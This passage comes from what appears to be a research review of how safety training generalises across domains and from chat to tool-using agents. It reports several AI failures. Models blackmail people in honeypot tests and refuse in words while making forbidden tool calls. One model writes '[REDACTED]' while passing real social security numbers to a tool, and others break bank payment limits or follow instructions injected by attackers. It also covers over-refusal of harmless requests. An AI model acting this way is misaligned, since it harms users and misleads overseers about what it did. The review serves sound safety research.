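| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |

The gap between the domains is 2 percentage points in the first row and 30 in the last, although the line is the same. So the percentage of a lesson that transfers depends on how thoroughly the model learned it.

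One possible explanation for such a line is that each question has a threshold, and a model gives a bad answer when its general recklessness $t$ exceeds that threshold. If the thresholds in a domain follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the probit of the bad-answer rate is $(t-\mu)/\sigma$. If $t$ is the same in both domains, plotting the new domain's probit against the trained domain's gives a straight line, with a slope equal to the trained domain's spread divided by the new domain's. Nobody has measured these thresholds, but the idea fits the persona explanation, in which bad medical advice and bad repair advice come from the same character.

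### How well the line predicts

Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two kinds of bad answers: unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and sycophantic agreement on legal or medical questions. They varied the training settings widely, so that some models barely picked up the bad behaviour and others adopted it almost completely. Each run gave one data point for each pair of domains.

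In all 14 pairs in the main analysis, a single line for all five models had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. (An $R^2$ of 1 means that the line accounts for all the variation between runs.)

To test how well the line predicts results for new models, they also fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, $R^2$ was negative, which means that always guessing the fifth model's own average would have been more accurate. OLMo-3-7B was an exception, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

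The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points for both kinds of bad answer. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from an occasional one, but not to rule out a failure that happens once in a hundred answers.

The line also can't predict behaviour in a domain that nobody has tested, because its intercept and slope come from other models' scores in both domains.

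Any predicted rate also depends on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues graded 547,156 answers under two sets of instructions. The judge marked 25.4% as unsafe under their own instructions and 4.3% under the stricter ones that Betley and colleagues had used for emergent misalignment. The points lay close to a line under both, so the relationship seems less sensitive to the instructions than the rates are.

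### Changing the slope

A developer who wants to limit transfer to other domains might try the standard ways of restraining training, such as penalising large parameters or restricting updates to a simple form. On the model that Mukherjee and colleagues studied most closely, these methods changed the slope by at most 0.13. They mostly moved the model along the same line, so the training transferred less only because the model had learned less.

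A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Changing which layers were trained had a larger effect. Training only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice gave a slope of 0.37 for home repairs, compared with 0.63 for training only the first three. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains.

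A lower slope doesn't guarantee fewer bad answers, because the intercept can change too. The researchers therefore compared pairs of runs whose rates of bad answers in the trained domain differed by no more than two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate in other domains by a median of 2 points. When both runs gave bad answers at least half the time in the trained domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

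It isn't clear why depth matters. When the researchers instead added an "unsafe" direction to the activations of a model they hadn't fine-tuned, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

Sycophancy, by contrast, hardly faded between domains, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice. Another possibility is that the questions were too alike in form. In the published training examples, the legal and medical users both give their name and then state a false belief, so a model could learn to agree with anyone who writes that way.

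### Would good answers follow the same line?

Mukherjee and colleagues measured bad traits, so applying the line to good ones is an inference. If every answer is either safe or unsafe, the safe rate is $1-p$, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the safe rates lie on a line with the same slope and the opposite intercept. But those points come from models that lost good behaviour during training, and models that gain it might follow a different line.

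The closest evidence comes from a useful skill, reading comprehension. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Most of the results again lay close to straight lines, and training later layers again gave lower slopes. The researchers scored the answers against reference answers, so the pattern doesn't depend on a model judge. But a model may acquire conduct such as honesty or caution in a different way from reading comprehension.

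If the pattern holds for good conduct, a developer who trains a model to be careful about medicines and wants it to be careful about firmware too shouldn't train only the last layers.

### Preference training in a new domain

Karouzos and colleagues studied training that was meant to improve answers. They compared SFT with five preference methods: DPO, KTO, GRPO, PPO (an older RL algorithm) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss). They trained two pretrained models on three tasks and changed the domain for the test:

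- Summaries: from Reddit posts to news articles.
- Helpful answers: from engineering questions to cooking questions.
- Safety: from cybercrime to violence and physical harm.

Summaries showed the largest losses. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B. A win means that a model judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

| Training, all on Reddit posts | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
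|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO and GRPO did equally well on news, but DPO had done much better on Reddit posts, so its score dropped 32 points from Reddit to news while GRPO's dropped only 4. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from these drops that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. However, most of DPO's improvement over SFT alone did transfer, since it gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. A developer choosing between these methods should compare their scores in the new domain rather than the size of the drop.

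The effect on helpfulness barely dropped from engineering to cooking, partly because the judge was lenient. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers answered that they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. The usual judge rated answers like this as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers written in the wrong domain's style, the DPO model's win rate fell by almost 4 points.

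On safety, the researchers report that refusal of cybercrime requests didn't transfer to requests about violence. But some of the training barely worked on cybercrime itself. GRPO raised Llama's cybercrime safety score only from 38.4% to 43.9%, so there was little to transfer. Training OLMo-3-7B with KTO and no SFT worked better, and the model scored 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence.

### Bringing the new domain into training

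Karouzos and colleagues also tried to close the gap with pseudo-labelling, which needs questions from the new domain but no human preferences. They had a larger "teacher" model answer each question, then trained with the teacher's answer as the better one and the dataset's original answer as the worse one.

Training on the teacher's answers to news prompts raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%, and SFT's from 36.1% to 83.4%. The improvement could have come from the quality of the teacher's answers rather than their domain, so the researchers also had the same teacher answer the Reddit prompts. DPO on those answers reached only 62.9% on news, so most of the gain came from training on news prompts. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked about as well as all of it.

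The summaries became less varied. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit posts and 0.24 after DPO, but only 0.07 to 0.08 when SFT, DPO and similar methods used pseudo-labels. Articles about food fads, a Greek island and football all got summaries that began "The article discusses". Judging one summary at a time can't reveal this repetition. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, with scores of 0.22 and 0.25, perhaps because they train on the model's own attempts.

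Pseudo-labelling trains the model on examples from the new domain, so its success isn't evidence of transfer. A curator may therefore gain more from a few examples from a distant domain than from many from a familiar one, but this doesn't help with domains the curator hasn't thought of.

### When stories about AIs stop working

OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs covers a greater range of distances. Training on such documents is called alignment midtraining when it comes between pretraining and post-training. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which had reported a large effect.

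Tice and colleagues wrote questions in which an AI must choose between a good and a bad action, basing some on articles about AI safety and others on textbooks. For each article question, they generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with these documents making up about 1% of the text. Documents about good choices cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions. On the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization that included safety examples.

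The apparent strong transfer in the textbook result was measured only with two-option questions. OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents. This had the expected effect on similar multiple-choice questions but made little consistent difference in chat and agent tests, which were less similar to the training material.

The effect was smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. On tasks less similar to the training data, even its direction was unpredictable. In chat, the model trained on bad choices did better on a test of concern for people's well-being than the model trained on good choices. Among the agent tests, the model trained on good choices did best at avoiding falsified logs and worst at checking long documents. On most of the chat tests, further RL improved alignment more than training on either set of documents.

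### Why did Anthropic's documents work?

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success. Training on documents and stories cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Several differences between the two experiments might explain the better result.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fictional dilemmas in which an AI chooses well or badly | Discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs |
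| Main character | Various invented AIs | Often Claude, the character the model later plays |
| Later training | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training | Ordinary conversations with a little safety data, followed in some runs by RL that rewarded harmlessness |
| Comparison | Good documents, bad documents or none | With or without the documents |
| Tests | A broad set of chat and agent tests | Mainly honeypots, questions about the constitution and automated audits |

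The results conflict less than they seem to. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's good documents helped on blackmail, the clearest test that the two experiments share. OpenAI's negative result comes mostly from tests that Anthropic didn't report.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which differences matter. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described AIs that pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice.

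In a later test that forced a choice between the policies, a model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. But this depended on the fine-tuning examples being perfectly neutral. When the researchers replaced 164 of them (2%) with examples that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

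The later training method also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by RL without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the fine-tuning examples leave out. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, which the models learned perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Removing worked examples of those two clauses from the documents reduced these gains. In a second test, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules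 less often after fine-tuning.

These experiments used artificial settings and mostly one training run per condition, but they suggest that later training explains much of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. OpenAI's RL did not specifically reward the model for acting on what it had read, whereas Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour. Li and colleagues also got good results from documents, and they too followed the documents with fine-tuning on good answers. OpenAI could test this explanation by adding the same safety training to all three of its models and checking whether the one trained on good documents then does better than the others.

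### Can anyone measure distance before training?

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested whether training transfers further between related subjects. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of Americans' answers to survey questions on one topic, then measured how well it matched their answers on seven others. Jo used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn the model's distribution into the public's.

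Training on almost any topic improved the match on the others. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture surrounding technology after training on technology. These pairs look related, but Jo had no separate measure of relatedness to compare with the results.

Some of the general improvement may come from models learning to be suitably unsure, which has little to do with opinions. In an earlier experiment on mixed topics, training cut the average distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Rescaling the original model's confidence by one fixed factor, with no training, cut it to 0.17. Any of the eight topics could teach a model to be suitably unsure, which would explain why nearly every pair improved, but not why the related pairs improved most.

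*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used an artificial dataset made of "domains", which generate sequences of symbols, and "tasks", which determine which part of a sequence to return. The researchers set how similar each was to the others, then trained a small model to give the wrong kind of output for one combination of domain and task. Changing the task weakened the effect much more than changing the domain, as in the study's tests with ordinary language. In those ordinary-language tests, though, bad behaviour transferred easily between giving advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

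Mukherjee and colleagues tested their line mostly on advice, so it may not hold when the task changes as well as the domain. For the firmware on the 400 pump controllers, moving from advising a technician to writing the update script could matter more than moving from medicine to engineering.

The effect can appear to fade with distance only because questions in the new domain are harder to answer badly. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room for harmful advice, while a request to summarise a maths passage leaves almost none. In the same study, a model judge rated how much room each prompt left for a harmful answer, based on the prompt alone, and fine-tuned models gave more bad answers to the prompts with higher ratings.

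*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) proposes a way to estimate transfer from a model's internals before fine-tuning. The method predicts which sparse-autoencoder features SFT will change, then measures how strongly each new domain depends on those features. One version compares the features' activity with and without worked examples from the domain in the prompt. Unlike the probit line, the method doesn't require scores from other fine-tuned models.

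## Does training on conversations carry over to agents that use tools?

Changing the task seems to weaken transfer more than changing the subject does, and giving a model tools changes the task a lot. Suppose a developer wants an agent to install the firmware on the 400 pump controllers. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model can then write structured calls, such as `install_firmware(devices="all")`, as well as ordinary text. A separate program, called the scaffold, reads each call, runs it and adds the result to the conversation.

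In this loop, the model's tool calls don't have to match what it writes. The model could write "I'd start with a single controller" and issue the call for all 400 in the same turn, and the scaffold would run that call. In a chat, the careful sentence would have been most of a good answer, because a technician would still have to act on it.

### Refusing in words while acting through tools

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. In February 2026 they tested six models then at or near the frontier, in six domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had mock tools and seven harmful scenarios, such as pulling the records of patients in a drug trial. They ran every scenario with three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to check authorisation first, and one that encouraged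 it to use tools. Together with some legitimate requests, this made 17,420 runs.

Fixed rules decided whether a call was forbidden, so those scores don't depend on a model judge. A run with a forbidden call counts towards the "GAP" rate if the model refused the request in its final message, and as a leak if it revealed personal data in that message. The table gives percentages of the harmful runs.

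| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal and forbidden call, neutral prompt | Leak, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 21 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 4 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 4 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 8 | 46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 7 | 57 |

Most of the forbidden calls came with no refusal. Refusing a request but making the forbidden call anyway, the contradiction that gives the benchmark its name, was fairly rare in five of the six models. The exception was GPT-5.2. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. It also sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real social security number in the call.

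Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its tendency not to use tools, since it made no call in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. That seems a little harsh, because in most of these domains any call to a data-access tool counts as forbidden, so making no call is the right response.

The text score uses only the last message, which the model writes after all its tool calls. A model might fetch the records, see what they contain and then decline to show them. This is still a failure, because a real query would already have reached the database, but it's a different failure from saying no and acting anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their score can't always separate the two.

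### Are there two pathways?

Their explanation is the dual pathway hypothesis. Safety training mostly rewards good text, and the model may choose tools through partly separate processes that this training didn't reach. They present this as a hypothesis because behaviour alone can't reveal the mechanism. Their own data are evidence against a complete separation, because one paragraph of safety instructions, which is ordinary text, cut forbidden tool calls by 15 to 42 percentage points.

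In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The versions with tools named specific tools, so the wording also differed slightly.

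For each model, they then found a "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless chat prompts. Activity along this direction fell in four of the five models when tools were present, and lower activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. This is evidence against two unrelated pathways. But restoring the activity to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most models, usually by stopping the model from calling any tool. Larger increases nearly eliminated unsafe calls but also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

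A single refusal signal that weakens when tools are present would explain part of this, though clearly not all of it. The direction may also be a poor measure in some models. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often, so it may not control refusal in Qwen, which has the largest gap.

### Changing only the tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts identical. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B handled payments for a simulated bank that limited each payment to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. The requests were routine, and no attacker tried to trick the models.

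Without tools, Llama never proposed breaking the rules, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the payment as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model without tools refused to send $2,000 because of the limit, but with tools it announced and made two payments of $1,000. Pressure doesn't seem to explain this, because Llama broke the rules least often (12%) when the request described an emergency.

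The same study compared attempts with completed violations. On prompts that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden payment 82% of the time when the software blocked such payments, and completed one 41% of the time when it didn't. A developer who counts only completed harm would miss many attempts. The exact gap is less certain, because in the published example the model's first call differed between the two versions, although its input should have been identical up to that point.

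*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) covers a different threat, in which the user is harmless and an attacker hides instructions in a file, an email or a web page. The benchmark tested five models on 120 such cases, each placed inside a 64-turn working conversation. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1. The benchmark has no chat version, so it can't measure how much less safe the models become when they gain tools.

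It does show that the scaffold affects how often attacks succeed. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one scaffold, OpenClaw, and 48.6% in another, Nanobot. For attacks by email, the rates were 45.0% in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot. An agent's safety score therefore describes the combination of model and scaffold.

Sonnet never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action in any domain on OpenClaw. Some of its other defences seem to depend on how content is worded. In a small set of cases, it checked other sources when a web page contained an order, but accepted similar content stated as fact.

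### Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4

Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail on the lack of tool use in its safety data, so that the model fell back on its pretraining. Chat data had been enough when people mostly used Claude to chat. The other explanations they considered were that the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that training for other abilities had generalised badly.

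Several results led them to favour the gap in the data as the explanation. Improving the safety data reduced misbehaviour, and so did training on stories about well-behaved AIs, which changed the model's expectations but not its later training. Misbehaviour also kept falling during further RL, though it might have risen if either of the other two explanations were right.

The last piece of evidence is the weakest, because that RL used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. It shows little about what RL on coding or office work might have done to Claude 4. The success of stories about good AIs in reducing blackmail doesn't prove the proposed cause either, since they might reduce it whatever the cause.

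The most direct remedy is to make safety training look more like agent work. Kutasov and colleagues started with RL conversations in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, usually with little or no system prompt. They left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied system prompts. A system prompt might, for example, describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request is supposedly acceptable.

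Scores on the honeypot evaluations improved faster during training when the training data included some of these altered conversations. The size of the effect is unclear, because Kutasov and colleagues plot the scores without giving numbers and describe the result inconsistently. They write in the introduction that the method "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but in the results section they report a "small but significant" improvement in the rate of progress. The more cautious description is probably safer to rely on.

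The tool definitions may not account for most of the improvement, because the new system prompts sometimes included arguments for bad behaviour, as the honeypots do. One run with only the tool definitions and another with only the system prompts would separate the two effects.

### Why do some conversations carry over?

Agents may not need safety data with tools, because chat data alone can help them substantially. Training on the difficult-advice conversations, which contained no tools, nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots. OpenAI's trait training also improved results on a test of deceptive tool use, though it didn't specifically train good behaviour with tools.

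The OpenAI gain is fairly modest. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that refusals on that test rose from 14.5% to 30.6%. On prompts that neither model refused, the average score rose from 0.050 to 0.122, where 1 is best, so the trained model still did very badly when it went ahead with the task.

The studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose chat training cuts harmful text from 90% to 10% and harmful tool calls from 90% to 50%. A study that compares text with tool calls in the finished model finds a 40-point gap and concludes that safety failed to transfer, while one that compares tool calls before and after training finds a 40-point improvement and concludes that safety did transfer. *Mind the GAP*, the bank study and the matched-request tests by Gupta and colleagues all examine finished models, so they show that a lot of bad behaviour remains, but not how much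 the chat training removed.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, compared models before and after training, with little except the format differing between training and test. They gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages. The models used it for 8% to 90% of harmful requests, compared with 95% to 100% of harmless requests about the same pages. About a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal. The researchers then trained models to refuse the same harmful requests in plain text, without tools.

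This reduced harmful calls in three of the combinations of model and training recipe, without stopping the models from using the tool for harmless requests. So even plain refusals carry over to some extent, although some harmful calls remained and the researchers used only one random seed. Fewer calls don't always mean less harm. Before any of this training, Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory to about 60% of them.

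One likely reason advice worked so well for Anthropic is that the harm in the blackmail test is visible in what the model writes. The model has to write an email containing a threat, and a model trained on conversations has learned a great deal about threats. By contrast, a call that sends $2,000 looks like any other payment. To see what's wrong with it, the model has to compare the amount with a limit stated elsewhere in the prompt.

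The model may also need a chance to think in words before it acts. In Anthropic's published example, the trained model lists five options, including blackmail, and rejects the unethical ones before doing anything. The advice data taught this kind of weighing, but a model that goes straight to a tool call has no opportunity to do it.

Thinking first isn't enough, however. In one *Mind the GAP* run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security, but then tried to read four production credentials because it assumed the access controls would stop anything improper. It misjudged whose job it was to prevent the harm. An example of a refusal doesn't address that mistake, but an answer that explains who is responsible for what might.

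No study has varied these factors one at a time. Running the difficult-advice model on the bank task would be an easy first step. If its misbehaviour there barely fell, what the model learned probably depends on harm being visible in the text.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes much further, arguing that training can't make agents safe because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised, and the text doesn't contain that information. The bank study is a counterexample to the general claim, since the prompt stated the limit and the models broke it anyway. But the argument is persuasive for some of the *CLAWSAFETY* attacks, because an agent often can't tell from an email whether the sender has the right to redirect a payment.

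The paper therefore recommends enforcing the limits with software outside the model. In *Mind the GAP*, such software cut leaks by 6 to 31 points with the neutral prompt. It didn't detectably reduce attempts at forbidden calls, but the models received notice of a block only after their first attempt, so the software could hardly have prevented that attempt.

### Training on whole agent runs

A more direct approach is to train on trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's runs, including every tool call and its result. The choice of trajectories matters, because *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training on harmless agent data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful tasks.

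In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built about 18,700 examples for this purpose. They began with 240 potentially harmful sequences of abstract actions, such as searching the web, downloading a file and running it. They filled in each step with simulated tools, then had a language model write both harmful and harmless requests that used the same sequence. They paired the harmless requests with full multi-step runs and the harmful ones with written refusals. A model trained on these examples can't decide when to refuse from the tools alone.

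The table gives results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful agent tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

| Model | Refuses harmful tasks | Refuses harmless tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |

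Two of the three models got better at useful work, probably because the harmless runs taught them to use tools. When Zhang and colleagues removed the harmless examples from their training data, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%, well below where it started. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* warns that refusal training severely impairs agents on multi-step tasks, and this result supports the warning for training sets with too high a proportion of refusals.

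Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that sees a computer screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. They used 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks, 460 runs in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a phishing page and still finishes the task, and 81 refusals. They then varied the mixture while keeping the number of training steps the same.

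| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and hazard runs | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary runs and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals, 3% of the full set, account for nearly all of the improvement in safety. This is surprising because the users' instructions in the attack test are harmless and the danger comes from the surroundings, which is closer to the hazard runs than to the refusals. The scoring may explain part of the result, since an attack counts as avoided if the harm doesn't happen, even if the agent refused the task or failed at it. But the agent didn't refuse everything, since it still completed about half the ordinary tasks.

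Replacing the hazard runs with extra refusals left the safety score almost unchanged but lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 6.5 points. A final round of RL, which rewarded only finishing tasks, raised completion to 54.2% and lowered attack avoidance by just 2 points.

Training on refusals can do damage that a developer's own tests miss. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that training on stock refusals in widely used public tool-use data cut a model's accuracy on an outside test of tool calling from 88.0% to 31.4%, while results on every test in the training domain looked perfect. The paper recommends writing good examples of every decision an agent has to make, including asking and confirming, because bad examples didn't substitute for them. For the firmware, that would mean writing some runs in which the agent updates one controller, checks it and carries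 on, and others in which it stops to ask whether the old version can be restored.

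## When does a lesson spread where it should not?

Training on the antidepressant answer should make a model slower to tell people to stop taking a medicine. That hesitation would be dangerous for someone whose throat is swelling after a dose of penicillin, who needs to stop taking it and call an ambulance at once. So a developer wants good behaviour to spread, but only to situations where it is still good.

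Over-refusal, where a model also declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is the best-studied failure of this kind. Some of the gains from OpenAI's trait training came with more refusals, even in everyday chat.

### How XSTest works

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. They include where to buy a can of coke, how to gut a fish, how to build a weapon in Minecraft and what James Bond's social security number is. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing a few words at a time. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless questions but fails on the harmful ones.

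Röttger and colleagues read each response and marked it as an answer, a refusal or a partial refusal. One model partially refused by warning that killing time at an airport is unsafe before suggesting ways to do it. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 22% partially. Removing its default system prompt cut these rates to 14% and 16%. The researchers blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacts to particular words regardless of context.

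### An almost perfect safety score

*Safety for Whom?* starts from a realistic policy that a public-sector assistant should refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same topics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse about 40,000 harmful political requests. In the run described below, the training data included no harmless requests.

| Measure | Before | After |
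|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful political requests | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Gives unsafe answers on three broader safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Refuses harmless XSTest questions | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The model in the second row saw only political requests in training, and its safety scores improved on many other subjects. Those scores alone can't establish that the lesson transferred well because, as in Del Pinal and colleagues' study of ethical constitutions, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To see whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, we also need its refusal rate on harmless requests that look similar to harmful ones.

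The model could have been reasonably safe without such a high rate of over-refusal. ThinkSafe, an earlier method that *Safety for Whom?* builds on, trained the same model on many kinds of harmful request. In its published results, the model averaged 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks, with only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. The two studies may have used different prompts and settings, but most users would surely prefer the ThinkSafe version.

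### What does a refusal attach to?

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Training a model to refuse this request can lead it to associate refusal with cabinets, documents and offices as well as with theft. These associations resemble the accidental patterns in chunky post-training, except that here every harmful example contributes some.

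To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. The filing-cabinet request became a question about getting the documents legally. They call these harmless versions refusal triggers. A version of Llama 3 without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of them before training and 100% after SFT on refusals alone. When the training also included general helpful answers, it still refused 71%. With looser paraphrases, which dropped some of the original details, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

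Xue and colleagues then wrote helpful answers to the triggers and added them to the training data. Adding 248 of these examples reduced over-refusal more than adding about 22,000 general-purpose ones did. Refusals of ordinary user requests fell from 57% to 21%, but the rate of harmful compliance on one safety benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because the comparison model over-refused so badly that it rejected 96% of a set of school maths problems.

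The wording of the refusal matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits safety answers into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow. Kim and Kim fine-tuned pretrained models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, varying only the form of the safety answers. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Safety answers in training | Answers harmless XSTest questions | Complies with harmful requests (two benchmarks) |
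|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

The model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on stock refusals with reasons, but gave instructions after training on reasons alone. A stock refusal fits any request, so a model can learn to produce it without identifying what is wrong. Writing that counterfeiting money is illegal, by contrast, requires the model to represent the counterfeiting.

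The stock-refusal version is also close to the control missing from Del Pinal and colleagues' study. Training on stock refusals was enough to make models refuse plain harmful requests. On four harder benchmarks, which included jailbreaks, training on reasons helped somewhat. Compliance averaged 25% with stock refusals and 20% with reasons alone, and the difference was larger in Mistral-7B (27% and 15%).

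### Training on both sides of the boundary

The main remedy in *Safety for Whom?* is boundary data, meaning harmless questions that closely resemble the harmful ones. The researchers generated pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in what the user wants done. One harmless question asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. Its harmful partner asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of that policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to refuse the second request, and the researchers present the boundary as a choice for whoever deploys the model.

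They added about 5,000 of the harmless questions to the training data. They applied a drift penalty to these, while the model continued to learn refusals from the harmful requests. They then tested it on 1,539 new pairs:

| Training data | Refuses the harmful request | Refuses the harmless partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 91.9% | 32.9% | 59 points |
| Refusals and boundary data | 87.7% | 4.2% | 84 points |

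This comparison comes from a different run than the one in which the model refused 74% of XSTest. The model answered about 440 more of the harmless questions and refused 64 fewer of the harmful ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for a civics tutor, but it could be a bad one where a single harmful answer does great damage.

In a later comparison, training on a checked version of the boundary data cut refusals of the harmless partner questions from 53.0% to 4.6%, but over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. Training on harmless political questions therefore reduced over-refusal only in politics, even though training on political refusals had caused it in many other subjects.

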